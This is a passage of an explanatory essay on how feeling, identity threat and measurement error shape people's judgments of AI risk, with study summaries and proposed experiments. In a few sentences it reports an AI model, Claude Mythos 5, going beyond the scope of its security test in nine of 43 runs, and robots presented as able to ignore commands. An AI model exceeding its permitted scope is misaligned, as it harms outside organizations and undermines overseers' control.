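The gap between voters and experts doesn't measure how much dread the voters felt. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they cannot tell whether emotive subjects such as terrorism led voters to overestimate the risks, or whether experts underestimated risks that their own work might create. They emailed 8,000 experts and got 120 responses, and unusually worried or unusually relaxed people may have been more likely to reply. No one can yet check most of the answers, because the period in question runs into the 2030s and 2040s.

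Fear of AI also depends on the job it would do. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 10,000 people about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. People were more afraid when they thought a job needed human qualities, such as warmth or sincerity, that AI lacked. As with the patients in Zhou and colleagues' study, part of this fear could come from a reasonable expectation that AI would do the job badly.

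*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether frightening news about extinction distracts people from more ordinary harms, as it might if dread of AI were a single feeling that competed for their attention. In three experiments, 10,800 people from the United States and Britain (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*) read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they still worried more about present problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than about catastrophe.

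The experiments provide good evidence against the idea of distraction, but less evidence about whether the fear of catastrophe was justified, because a headline can inform readers as well as arouse feeling. For example, a reader who learns for the first time that scientists worry about extinction has a reason to raise her estimate of the risk.

### Checking a set of ratings for the influence of feeling

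The experiments and surveys suggest three patterns to look for in ratings of AI risk. Each has other possible explanations, which the assessor should rule out before attributing the pattern to feeling.

**Ratings of risk and benefit move in opposite directions.** The assessor asks people to rate at least a dozen uses of AI for risk and later for benefit, then calculates the correlation between the two ratings. A strongly negative correlation may mean that one feeling produced both ratings. But low risk and high benefit may really go together, as in a medical model that is both safer and more useful because it misses fewer tumours. People may also have subtracted the benefits from the risks, or the list may contain only obviously good and obviously bad uses.

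To deal with these explanations, the list should include some uses that are both risky and valuable, such as AI that designs drugs and could also design poisons, and some that are neither, such as AI that writes limericks. The instructions should ask for the chance and size of the harm "before counting any benefit". If test results exist for the systems on the list, the assessor can check whether risk and benefit are correlated in the results as they are in the ratings. A correlation of −.5 in the ratings is unsurprising if error rates and usefulness correlate similarly in the tests.

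An experiment gives better evidence than a correlation. The assessor can tell one group that the company's AI agent saves ten hours of work a week and another that it saves one, then ask both groups how likely the agent is to delete current records. If the first group gives a lower estimate, the assessor should ask why before attributing the difference to feeling, because some people may have reasoned that an agent doing so much work must have been tested thoroughly.

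**Raters ignore probability.** The assessor describes the same harm to two groups but gives each group a different probability. The loss of records in the manager's claim would cost $200,000, so the expected loss is $200 at a probability of 0.1% and $2,000 at 1%. If both groups would pay about the same for a better backup, they may be responding to the thought of losing the records rather than the chance of it.

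Before drawing that conclusion, the assessor should check that the question did not tell people to assume the harm would happen, as Brauner and colleagues' question about value did. People may also not believe the stated probability, especially if it comes from the company selling the agent, so it helps to ask them afterwards what figure they had in mind. A scale from 1 to 7 cannot record a tenfold difference, so it is better to have people answer in amounts of money or numbers of people harmed.

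**Ratings shift under time pressure.** The assessor randomly assigns people to answer quickly or slowly and compares their ratings. If hurried people see more risk and less benefit, or the reverse, they may be relying on feeling. They may also be misreading the questions, or giving the same answer to everything to finish sooner. Random mistakes tend to weaken a correlation, so they would not easily explain why Finucane and colleagues found a stronger one between risk and benefit ratings under time pressure, but using one hasty answer for both questions could strengthen it.

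Researchers can include a few questions with known answers, such as whether cars or trains kill more people per mile, to measure how much rushing reduces accuracy. They can repeat a few items to measure how much it reduces consistency. If people answer differently under time pressure, their slower answer isn't necessarily better. An engineer who has investigated a hundred software failures may recognize a dangerous design in three seconds, then wrongly decide it is safe after thinking for ten minutes.

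All three patterns can come from liking AI as well as from dreading it. An enthusiast may rate every use as safe and valuable, which produces the same negative correlation between risk and benefit as a pessimist's ratings. He may be equally calm about a 0.1% and a 1% chance of losing the records, and his estimate of the risk may fall under time pressure.

Favourable feeling needs particular attention when most of the information about a system concerns its benefits, as in a product announcement. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, praise for a technology's benefits lowered ratings of its risk, but passages that played down its benefits did not raise those ratings. The replication also found a stronger inverse relation between ratings of risk and benefit among people who were in a pleasant mood for unrelated reasons, although few participants were in a bad mood, which limits the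 comparison. A panel that has just watched an impressive demonstration should therefore check its risk estimates as carefully as one that has just read about a disaster.

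## Measuring threats to human distinctiveness and status

People's estimates of AI risk may also depend on how AI makes them feel about being human. The same feature of a machine can increase both discomfort and danger, so an experiment on identity threat should change how human a machine seems without changing the harm it could do, but few experiments have managed this.

### Robots that look or act like people

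In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) showed Italians photographs of three kinds of robot. Mechanical robots looked nothing like people, humanoids had a roughly human shape but were plainly machines, and androids closely copied the human body. In the first study, 182 people each saw one robot and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with four statements about the damage it could do. The average was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. Mechanical robots and androids differed by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large gap. The average for androids was still below the neutral midpoint of 4, so on average people disagreed that androids would do damage.

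In the second study, 51 psychology students rated how damaging each of the three kinds of robot seemed and how far it blurred the line between humans and machines. Androids scored highest on both. Controlling for blurring reduced the effect of robot type on perceived damage but did not eliminate it, so the researchers concluded that androids seem damaging partly because they blur the line.

Androids may also seem damaging because they would be more useful to criminals. Two of the four statements concern human worth and relationships, but the other two are claims about hazard, namely that the robot "could easily be used for evil" and that it will soon control humans. A robot that can pass for a person is better suited to fraud than one shaped like a snake, so someone who cared nothing for human uniqueness could still give the android a higher score. Ferrari and colleagues acknowledge that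 the scale mixes several fears and report a similar pattern for each statement.

In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) measured realistic threat and identity threat on separate scales of five statements each. They showed 311 Americans a documentary-style video that included an interview with either an android or a humanoid. Both robots said the same words. Half of the participants heard that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at tasks such as tennis and chess, and the rest heard only that robots could do these tasks. Everyone then rated the threat from robots in general.

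| | Android | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| **Realistic threat, told that robots outperform humans** | 4.88 | 4.25 |
| **Realistic threat, not told** | 4.33 | 4.49 |
| **Identity threat, told that robots outperform humans** | 4.56 | 3.65 |
| **Identity threat, not told** | 3.87 | 3.74 |

Among people who heard that robots outperform humans, those who saw the android scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher on realistic threat and 0.6 higher on identity threat than those who saw the humanoid. Hearing about superior ability made no reliable difference to people who saw the humanoid. This pattern is surprising if people were reasoning only about jobs, since a robot can replace a worker without having a human face.

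In a pilot study, 85 other people judged the two robots about equally able, so the android's looks probably did not make it seem more skilled. The experiment is therefore some evidence that distinctiveness threat can affect judgments of harm. It isn't conclusive, because a robot's looks can also affect how much harm it could do. An android might replace a receptionist where a humanoid could not, and Yogeeswaran and colleagues point out that people would struggle to tell hostile androids from humans.

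In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) varied the robots' autonomy rather than their appearance. Americans watched a video that showed robots at work and presented them either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands or as able only to follow commands. People who saw the autonomous robots rated both realistic and identity threat higher, were more negative about robots and more opposed to robotics research. Both threats statistically accounted for the difference in attitudes, and realistic threat was often the more important.

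This experiment has a serious flaw as a test of identity threat. A robot that can ignore the command to stop is more dangerous than one that can't, so the video gave viewers evidence of hazard as well as a reason to feel less special. Even a calm viewer should have rated realistic threat higher after watching it.

### Changing the definition of human

People can also respond to a humanlike machine by changing their idea of what makes humans special. Santoro and Monin (2023) tested this in five studies with 5,111 participants. They began with 20 human attributes (listed in Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). Ten were shared with AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten were distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. In a check, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20, but the gap was much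 wider for the distinctive attributes.

About 800 people then read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher but did not rate the shared ones lower, although the researchers had expected them to. The researchers later tested whether readers were merely treating a non-human thing as human or guessing what answer the researchers wanted, and found that a brief mention of progress in AI was enough to produce the effect.

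*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports a different result from three experiments with 920 people in China. The experiments examined agency, the capacity to think and act, which the researchers measured using seven abilities such as planning and communication.

In the first experiment, 240 people read either that robots had reached a remarkable level of agency, such as ChatGPT, or that they had very little, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, or read nothing. On average, people rated the importance of agency to humans at 4.65 out of 7 in the high-agency group, 5.20 in the low-agency group and 5.01 in the group that read nothing. The difference between the high and low groups was about 0.6 standard deviations. The second experiment, with 350 people, found the same effect, and the high-agency text also increased distinctiveness threat by 0.84 standard deviations. Ratings of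 the importance of experience, such as having emotions and desires, hardly changed.

The third experiment changed distinctiveness threat directly. All 330 participants read the same paragraph about advances in robotic agency. Half then read that robots' behaviour was enough to establish that they had humanlike agency, and half read that it was not, because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The two groups differed by 1.39 standard deviations in distinctiveness threat but by only about 0.24 in how much importance they gave agency in defining humanity.

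The two sets of experiments suggest different ways of coping, though someone could use both. Santoro and Monin's participants placed more value on what machines lacked, whereas the Chinese participants placed less value on what machines had gained. One reason for the difference may be the comparison group, since reading about a Roomba brings machines to mind and reading about trees does not. Another possible reason, proposed in the paper on the Chinese experiments, is that the shared attributes in earlier work included some that people had long associated with machines, such as doing computations, so their importance had little room to fall.

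The wording of the questions may matter more. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute was to being human. The Chinese experiments used a single scale from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans". A participant who learns that ChatGPT can plan may move her answer towards robots because she now thinks planning is more essential for robots, even if she thinks it is no less essential for humans than before.

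People can cope in either way without denying what a machine can do. Someone who decides that planning was never central to humanity has accepted that the machine can plan, and can still ask what harm its plans might cause. The readers who played down the Erdős result to Aaronson came closer to dismissing what the machine could do.

### Reactions to generative AI

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Gabbiadini, Dimitri and colleagues (2023), in *Does ChatGPT Pose a Threat to Human Identity?*, showed people how well it could reproduce human conversation. These people reported more negative emotion than a control group, and those with more negative emotion saw ChatGPT as a greater threat, both realistic and symbolic. This could equally mean that emotion increases perceived threat or that people who recognize a threat feel worse.

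In a later experiment, *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 138 people, nearly all Italian, who had watched a nine-second video of a basketball shot. Two of the four groups saw the same flawless video, but one was told that an AI system had made it and the other that a professional had. The remaining groups saw faulty videos, and the faults made no reliable difference.

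People who thought AI had made the video reported more negative emotion (2.65 versus 1.88 out of 7) and more identity threat (4.20 versus 3.53). The AI label had no reliable effect on realistic threat (perceived danger to jobs and safety), anxiety about interacting with AI or plans to use it. If this result holds up, the label can make people feel that human identity is under threat without changing how much danger they see to jobs and safety.

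The researchers tested each scale separately, but showing that the label affects one threat and not the other requires comparing the two effects directly. They also excluded 37 people who misremembered who had made the video, and if more of these people were in one condition, the remaining groups may have differed from the start. The emotion score counted a lack of joy, happiness and desire as negative feeling, so part of the increase may have been disappointment. People had also answered a question about how they felt knowing who made the video, which drew attention to the label.

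### Whether the scales measure different things

Scores on the realistic and identity threat scales also tend to rise and fall together. Their correlation was .65 in the 2016 robot experiment and .80 in the 2026 video experiment, which adapted the same scales for AI.

Random error in the answers makes such correlations too low. The reliability of a scale is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for the error. This raises the correlation from .65 to .75 in the robot experiment, where the reliabilities are .82 and .91, and from .80 to .95 in the video experiment, where they are .82 and .87. A correlation of .75 is consistent with two distinct threats, but at .95 a high score on one scale almost guarantees a high score on the other.

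Both scales could be picking up a general dislike of AI. The video experiment allows a check, because people rated their attitude to AI before watching anything. Attitude correlated about equally with realistic threat (−.50) and identity threat (−.49), as one would expect if dislike influenced both. But among people with the same attitude score, the correlation between the two threats would still be about .74, so dislike accounts for only a little of the overlap. Some of the rest may come from wording, since both scales measure agreement with statements that a technology is threatening something, and some people agree with almost any such statement. The two threats may also actually occur together, as they did for the mathematics students.

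Workplace research has better separated the consequences of AI for workers. In *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior*, Yang (2026) surveyed 443 employees three times, four weeks apart. The employees first rated how likely AI was to replace their occupation and how bad that would be. Four weeks later, they answered separate questions about professional identity ("I know who I am, professionally and in my career"), job insecurity and the meaning of their work.

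| Correlation | Professional identity | Meaning of work | Job insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived risk of replacement** | −.19 | −.24 | .64 |
| **Professional identity** | | .59 | −.33 |
| **Meaning of work** | | | −.36 |

Yang's results suggest that these questions measure more than dislike of AI. A statistical model with one underlying factor, which should fit well if the answers reflected only that dislike, scored .55 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. A model that treated all six of the study's measures as separate scored .93. The correlations suggest that fear of losing a job and loss of professional identity are different experiences. Identity and meaning are harder to tell apart, since their correlation rises to about .79 after correction for measurement error.

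The questions about identity and meaning do not mention AI, which helps keep general dislike of AI out of the answers. So a low score may also have nothing to do with AI. For example, an employee may be unsure of her professional identity because she has just changed careers. The average identity score was 4.20 out of 5, so most of these employees had not lost much of their sense of professional identity.

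Interviews offer a check that does not depend on scales. Smoła, Młoźniak and colleagues (2025) interviewed 50 people in Poland for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population*. Unease about machines that undermine common-sense ideas of what defines a human being emerged as a separate theme from worries about unreliable technology and lack of control. So at least some people distinguish these concerns in their own words, even if they don't separate them clearly on a questionnaire.

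### Status and material interest in the 2016 election

Separating status threat from material interest is difficult even with good data from large surveys. In *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018), the political scientist Diana Mutz analysed surveys of the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. Changes in their finances had little to do with whether they moved towards Donald Trump. Their views on issues such as trade, China and immigration mattered more, and Mutz took these views as signs that Trump's supporters felt a loss of standing, as white people within the United States and as Americans in the world.

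The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data the same year in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*. He argued that her 2016 survey could not show whether status or economic interests mattered more, and that the answers from people surveyed twice were consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much. Mutz defended her interpretation in a reply.

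Much of the dispute is about what the answers mean. A voter who opposes trade with China may resent a rising rival, or she may work in a factory that competes with Chinese imports. Whether status or economics seems to explain her vote depends on whether the analyst counts her answer as status threat or material interest. Regression can estimate how strongly her answer predicts her vote, but it can't show why she gave that answer.

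Research on AI has the same problem. Yogeeswaran and colleagues count job losses as a realistic threat, whereas Yang treats job insecurity as a form of identity threat, because people who lose their jobs also lose the activities through which they express who they are. Both choices are reasonable, but moving the job questions from one category to the other could reverse a conclusion about which threat matters more. The charge that intellectuals play down AI to defend their status is similarly ambiguous, because they may be defending their income.

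### How measurement error creates a false effect

Even if everyone agreed on what each question meant, regression could still find an effect of identity threat where none exists. Suppose that people's ratings of AI risk depend only on how much evidence of hazard they have seen, and that the correlation between evidence and rating is .8. Suppose also that people who follow AI news closely see more of this evidence and more stories about machines outdoing humans, so that evidence and identity threat have a correlation of .5. Identity threat has no effect on the ratings, but its correlation with them is .8 × .5 = .4 because both are related to evidence.

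An analyst who wants to remove the influence of evidence can calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation between threat and rating among people who have seen the same amount of evidence. If R is the rating, T is threat and E is evidence, the formula is:

partial *r* = (*r*RT − *r*RE × *r*TE) / √[(1 − *r*RE²)(1 − *r*TE²)]

With a perfect measure of evidence, the top line is .4 − .8 × .5 = 0, which is correct. But suppose the analyst relies on a few survey questions about what people have read, with a reliability of .7. Random error multiplies each correlation with evidence by √.7, or .837. The correlation between evidence and rating falls to .669, and the one between evidence and threat falls to .418. The correlation between threat and rating is still .4. The formula now gives:

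(.4 − .669 × .418) / √[(1 − .448)(1 − .175)] = .12 / .675 = .18

Survey questions miss some of the evidence about AI risk that people have seen. If people who feel more identity threat have also tended to see more of that evidence, their threat scores will help predict their risk ratings even if the threat itself has no effect. An analyst who relied on those questions to control for evidence would then wrongly conclude that identity threat raises risk ratings among people who have seen the same evidence.

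A larger sample does not remove the false correlation. With 400 people, chance alone would produce a partial correlation this large in fewer than one in a thousand studies, so the false result would look convincing. Random error in the other two measures makes the false correlation smaller, but it would still be about .13 if ratings and threat each had a reliability of .8.

The same problem can make raters look more rational than they are. If the numbers were reversed, so that identity threat alone determined the ratings and the analyst measured it with a reliability of .7, evidence would still have a spurious partial correlation of .18 with the ratings. A panel that rated entirely out of wounded pride, or out of pleasure at human achievement, would then seem to be responding partly to evidence.

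Better measures reduce the error. If one set of questions about evidence has a reliability of .7, four comparable sets together have a reliability of about .9, which cuts the false correlation from .18 to .07. It is probably better to ask questions with correct answers, such as whether an AI agent has ever gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems, than to ask people how well informed they feel.

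A latent-variable model uses what several imperfect measures have in common to estimate something that nobody can observe directly. In effect, it corrects each correlation for measurement error before comparing them. In the example, it would give the correct answer, zero, if the analyst used the right reliability. If she assumed .8 when it was really .7, a false correlation of about .09 would remain. The researchers who ran the video experiment recommend such models because their threat scales overlap so much. But a model cannot fix a question that measures two things at once, such as whether robots will soon control humans.

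An experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning people to read a text that poses more or less identity threat. The two groups will then have seen about the same amount of evidence beforehand, so threat and evidence will be nearly uncorrelated, however badly the analyst measures evidence. This works only if the text itself contains no information about hazard. The third Chinese experiment came close, because both groups read the same account of what robots could do. But people who read that robots had humanlike agency might reasonably have expected them to pursue their own goals. The experiment also did not include a question about danger, though researchers could add one.

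### Attitudes, danger and newer systems

Most of this research measures attitudes, and only part of it concerns harm.

| Study | What people rated | Relevance to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrari and colleagues | Blurring of the human line; possible damage | Two of the four damage statements concern misuse or control |
| Yogeeswaran and colleagues | Realistic and identity threat; support for research | The realistic scale combines safety with jobs and resources |
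| Złotowski and colleagues | Realistic and identity threat; attitudes to robots and research | Same limit, and the video itself described a hazard |
| Santoro and Monin | How essential attributes are to being human | None |
| *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* | Distinctiveness threat; whether abilities are more essential to humans or robots | None |
| Gabbiadini and colleagues, on ChatGPT | Negative emotion; realistic and symbolic threat | The realistic scale includes safety, jobs and resources |
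| Gabbiadini and colleagues, on video | Negative emotion; both threats; anxiety; plans to use AI | The label had no reliable effect on realistic threat |
| Yang | Chance and severity of losing one's occupation to AI; identity, meaning and job insecurity | Direct for job loss, none for physical danger |

No participant in these studies estimated the probability of a specific harm by a specific date. Yang came closest, but tested whether the perceived risk of replacement predicted weaker identity, not whether a threat to identity raised the estimate of risk. The experiments therefore support the claim that humanlike machines can make people uneasy and more willing to agree that machines are a threat, but they do not show that identity threat would change an estimate like the manager's.

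Results about robots may not apply to current AI systems. The androids in the photographs had humanlike faces and skin, while a chatbot resembles people in its conversation. If people are disturbed by the blurred line between humans and machines, androids and chatbots should have similar effects. But if they dislike faces that are almost but not quite human, the android results may have little bearing on software without a face.

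Some of the experimental descriptions also now match real events. In 2017, a robot that could disregard commands was mostly a hypothetical presented to participants. An assessor now has to consider real cases, such as Claude Mythos 5 exceeding the scope of its test. The same video shown today would remind viewers of a documented hazard, so an increase in perceived threat would be even weaker evidence of identity threat.

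Control groups have changed too. In the first Chinese experiment, people who read nothing rated robots' agency at 4.41 out of 7, closer to the group that read about ChatGPT (5.18) than to the group that read about the Roomba (3.06). Most people now already know that AI can do impressive things, so reading another article about it may have less effect than it did a few years ago. A small difference between groups could mean that people have grown used to AI, a possibility that Santoro and Monin raise, or that everyone in the experiment already felt threatened.

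Researchers who reuse the list of 20 attributes should first ask people again which ones AI shares. Having a sense of humour and a personality were classed as distinctively human, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day may no longer see them that way.

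## Testing whether evidence or discomfort moves a judgment

To find out whether a judgment of danger depends on evidence of harm or on a machine's humanlike features, a researcher has to vary each separately and measure how much the judgment changes.

### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose the manager's company wants to know how its staff judge the AI agent that could delete customer records. A researcher writes four descriptions of it. In two of them the agent is a tool named RecordTidy that reports its work in log entries. In the other two its name is Maya, and it writes "I" and chats with the staff. For each name, one description gives weak evidence of harm (one wrong deletion in 1,000 test jobs) and one gives strong evidence (30 wrong deletions). Each employee reads one description, chosen at random, and rates from 0 to 100 how dangerous the agent is to the company's records. The average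 ratings might look like this:

| | Weak evidence of harm | Strong evidence of harm | Effect of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toollike agent** | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| **Humanlike agent** | 35 | 75 | 40 |
| **Effect of humanlikeness** | 15 | 15 | |

The staff are mostly responding to the test results. Stronger evidence, in the form of 29 extra wrong deletions, raised their ratings by 40 points whichever agent they read about. But making the agent more humanlike, with a name and a chatty manner, also raised their ratings by 15 points, however strong the evidence was.

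The effects may not simply add. If the humanlike agent had scored 70 with weak evidence and 75 with strong, the evidence would have moved its ratings by only 5 points. The average effect of evidence across both agents, 22.5 points, would obscure how little the test results affected people who read about Maya. Statisticians call such a difference between effects an interaction, and detecting it takes more people. With 200 employees whose ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the margin of error is about 7 points for the effect of humanlikeness and about 14 for the interaction.

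The same design can detect misplaced calm. If people found Maya charming, the humanlike agent might score 10 and 50, and the effect of humanlikeness would be −10.

These numbers don't show whether the ratings are right, since a 40-point rise could be too much or too little for 29 extra errors. The comparison between 40 and 15 also depends on the descriptions. If the researcher had written 300 wrong deletions instead of 30, the effect of evidence would probably have been larger.

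### Holding capability fixed

The 15 points indicate discomfort only if the descriptions differ in nothing relevant to the hazard. Capability is the main difficulty, because it can make a machine both more unsettling and more dangerous. An employee who reads that Maya chats may assume that it runs on a more advanced model, which could get around its permissions. The employee's higher rating would then come from a belief about the hazard, even if that belief is wrong.

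All four descriptions should therefore state that the agent runs on the same model with the same permissions, and that the company has changed only the agent's name and the wording of its messages. After people rate the danger, the researcher should ask how capable they think the agent is. If they rate Maya as more capable, the researcher should rewrite the descriptions or make capability a third factor, with eight descriptions instead of four. Either is better than controlling for the capability ratings statistically, because error in those ratings can leave a false effect of humanlikeness.

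The choice of harm also matters. Deleting records is a fairer test than fraud, because a friendly, humanlike manner makes fraud easier but doesn't help an agent delete records.

Readers also draw conclusions about an AI's motives from how intelligent it is said to be. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people, mostly British. In one typical study, people read that experts had rated a hypothetical system named OmegaAI as either extremely high or very low in intelligence, then rated from 1 to 7 how moral, trustworthy and dangerous it would be. People expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral.

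This inference is partly sensible, since a more intelligent system might understand moral rules better. But when Myers and Everett defined intelligence narrowly, as skill in achieving whatever goals a system has, people still expected a more intelligent AI to care more about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm. This expectation conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the philosophical claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. More capable models currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who credits intelligence instead could judge today's leading models correctly but badly misjudge a model released without that training.

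Describing the AI as more intelligent raised ratings of its danger in four studies, lowered them in two and made no reliable difference in at least two others. In the last study, people read about a breakthrough that made a very unintelligent AI superintelligent, and said how much this would change it. They expected it to become both more trustworthy (0.78 standard deviations above no change) and more dangerous (0.46). Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence has opposing effects on perceived danger because people think a smarter machine could do more harm but would want to do less.

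A similar cancellation could occur in the two-by-two experiment. If Maya's manner made people uneasy but also made them assume that Maya meant well, the two effects might offset each other, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that humanlikeness made no difference. The descriptions should therefore state how the agent behaved in tests as well as what it can do. Myers and Everett did not vary humanlikeness or evidence of harm, so their studies show what a researcher has to control rather than how much discomfort contributes to a judgment.

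### Experiments on humanlike design and AI labels

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, varied how humanlike a chatbot was. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a simulated chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot came in eight versions, which combined a picture of a computer or a photograph of a person, a code or the name David, and a machinelike or friendly style. People then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

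These changes had little effect. On the seven-point scale, the friendly style made the chatbot seem 0.29 points more human and the photograph 0.20, while the name made almost no difference. People did not trust any of the eight versions reliably more than the others.

Reani and colleagues instead base their conclusions about risk on correlations with how human each person found the chatbot. People who found it more human tended to trust its competence more, and people who trusted its competence more tended to see less risk. The researchers conclude that perceived humanlikeness indirectly lowers perceived risk, but their figures show a small overall relation in the other direction. Each extra point of perceived humanlikeness went with 0.07 points less perceived risk through trust in competence (0.218 × −0.320) but 0.15 points more apart from that trust, for a net rise of 0.08.

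The direct link between humanlikeness and risk was stronger among people who said they knew a lot about finance. They may have felt uneasy about a machine that seemed human, or recognized a sales technique. People judged the chatbot only after it had advised them, so liking the advice may have made it seem more human. The risk was losing money on a recommendation, which is a narrow part of what people mean by the danger of AI.

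*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, July 2026) reports an experiment with nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants all judged the same three slogans for a campaign to make people drink more water. Only the stated author differed. Some participants read that a human professional had written the slogans, and others read that an AI system had.

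People rated the slogans lower when they thought AI had written them, and trusted the author less to write a good one. The lower trust could reflect a reasonable belief about AI in general, but the lower ratings are harder to defend because people could read the slogans themselves. The AI label also made the task feel slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. It made people 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer their own slogan, a drop of about 13% relative to the average, mainly among the Dutch participants. Some may have felt that their contribution no longer mattered, while others may have reasoned that a machine could easily produce more slogans without them.

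Random assignment makes this result convincing. In *A moral Turing test*, by contrast, people guessed whether a person or a language model had written a piece of moral reasoning. They agreed less with the pieces they believed were AI-written, but in dilemmas involving personal harm they tended to agree more with the pieces the model had actually written. The belief may have lowered their agreement, or they may have guessed that the model wrote whatever they disliked.

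Nikolova and colleagues did not ask about danger. A lost sense of meaning can be a harm in itself, but it is not evidence that a system will injure anyone. Their method would also work for judgments of danger. A researcher could give all participants the same report of deleted records, tell some that an AI agent deleted them and others that an employee did, and ask how likely it is to happen again.

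### Two tests an assessor can run alone

An assessor who can't recruit 200 participants can run a rougher version of that experiment on herself. In the substitution test, she imagines a person, a company or an ordinary program doing the same damage as the AI, then estimates the risk again. If the estimate changes, she looks for a difference between the two cases that would affect the harm.

Suppose the manager gives the agent a 20% chance of trying to delete current records during the year, but gives a human contractor with the same error rate only 2%. A difference in workload can explain nearly all of this gap, even if it looks like prejudice against machines. If each of them makes the mistake once in 10,000 jobs, and the contractor does 200 jobs a year while the agent does 2,000, their chances of making it at least once are 2% and 18%. To check whether workload is her reason, she can estimate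 the risk for ten contractors who do 2,000 jobs between them. If she still gives them 2%, the number of jobs cannot be why she worries more about the agent.

Other differences can also justify a gap. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas ten contractors probably won't. A contractor can be afraid of losing her job. An ordinary program is more predictable than a model or a contractor, so its past record is a better guide to what it will do next. Each substitute brings its own associations, so trying at least two helps. A company is the natural choice for some worries. For example, someone who fears that AI will manipulate voters might picture an advertising firm that sends the same messages to the same people.

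Feelings can differ even when the harm is the same. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants reported more anger and fear, and less sympathy, towards an AI that made a driving decision than towards a human driver. These reactions don't show that participants thought the AI was more likely to cause a crash, so the substitution test should compare likelihood estimates as well as feelings.

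The test also applies to people who are calm about AI risk. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its security test in nine of 43 runs. A human security tester who did the same in nine of 43 jobs would probably lose the contract. Anyone who considers the model's behaviour a minor fault should be able to explain why they hold it to a lower standard. There may be a good reason, such as the missing safeguards, but the fact that the model is software is not enough, because the harm to the outside organizations does not depend on who or what caused it.

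The other test is to ask what evidence would change the estimate, and by how much. A written claim about harm already includes an observation that would lower the estimate. Before seeing any results, the assessor now writes down what her estimate would be after a good result and after a bad one. The manager might say that a clean run of 1,000 test jobs would lower her 20% to 10%, and that several wrong deletions would raise it to 60%. These figures are consistent only if she thinks a clean run is 80% likely, because 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. If she expects the agent to fail, her own figures imply that 20% is too low. If she would stay at 20% after either result, she should find out what her estimate depends on.

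She should then ask the same question about features that don't affect the harm. Would she lower the estimate if the agent stopped writing "I" and reported its work in log entries? If she would, and its permissions and test record have not changed, its manner is influencing her estimate.

Both tests rely on honest answers about imagined cases, and people often don't know what influences their judgments. If the assessor writes down her answers, a colleague can at least compare what she said she would do with what she did.

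### Objections that do not depend on consequences

Some people would answer that no evidence could change their view. An objection is consequence-insensitive if the person holds it unchanged whatever the harms and benefits turn out to be. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper reporting four studies, the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured how common such objections are.

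The researchers first analyzed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, and it surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Because headlines show how the media present a subject rather than why readers object to it, the researchers also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions.

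Opponents were a minority for every use, ranging from 6% to 44% of participants. Most opponents were consequence-insensitive, meaning they said their view would stay the same even if the use proved safe and beneficial. Most also objected no matter how much the use occurred, and thought it was wrong everywhere. People who gave these answers are a fairly small part of the public. If just over half of the opponents of the least popular use were consequence-insensitive, they would make up about 22% of all participants.

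The researchers then tested whether people judged each use separately. A statistical model with a single latent factor, or underlying attitude, fitted best. Someone who objected to AI art on moral grounds also tended to object to AI legal tools. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret the factor as a general moral sentiment rather than a set of judgments about the risks and benefits of each use. They also found that people who moralized AI usually gave practical reasons for opposing it.

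A single factor does not show which attitude underlies it. Distrust of the companies that build AI, for example, is a reason to object to all their products, and it is partly a belief about harm. The practical reasons people give may be excuses for a gut feeling or sincere additional reasons. Someone who thinks AI art is theft can also believe that it puts illustrators out of work.

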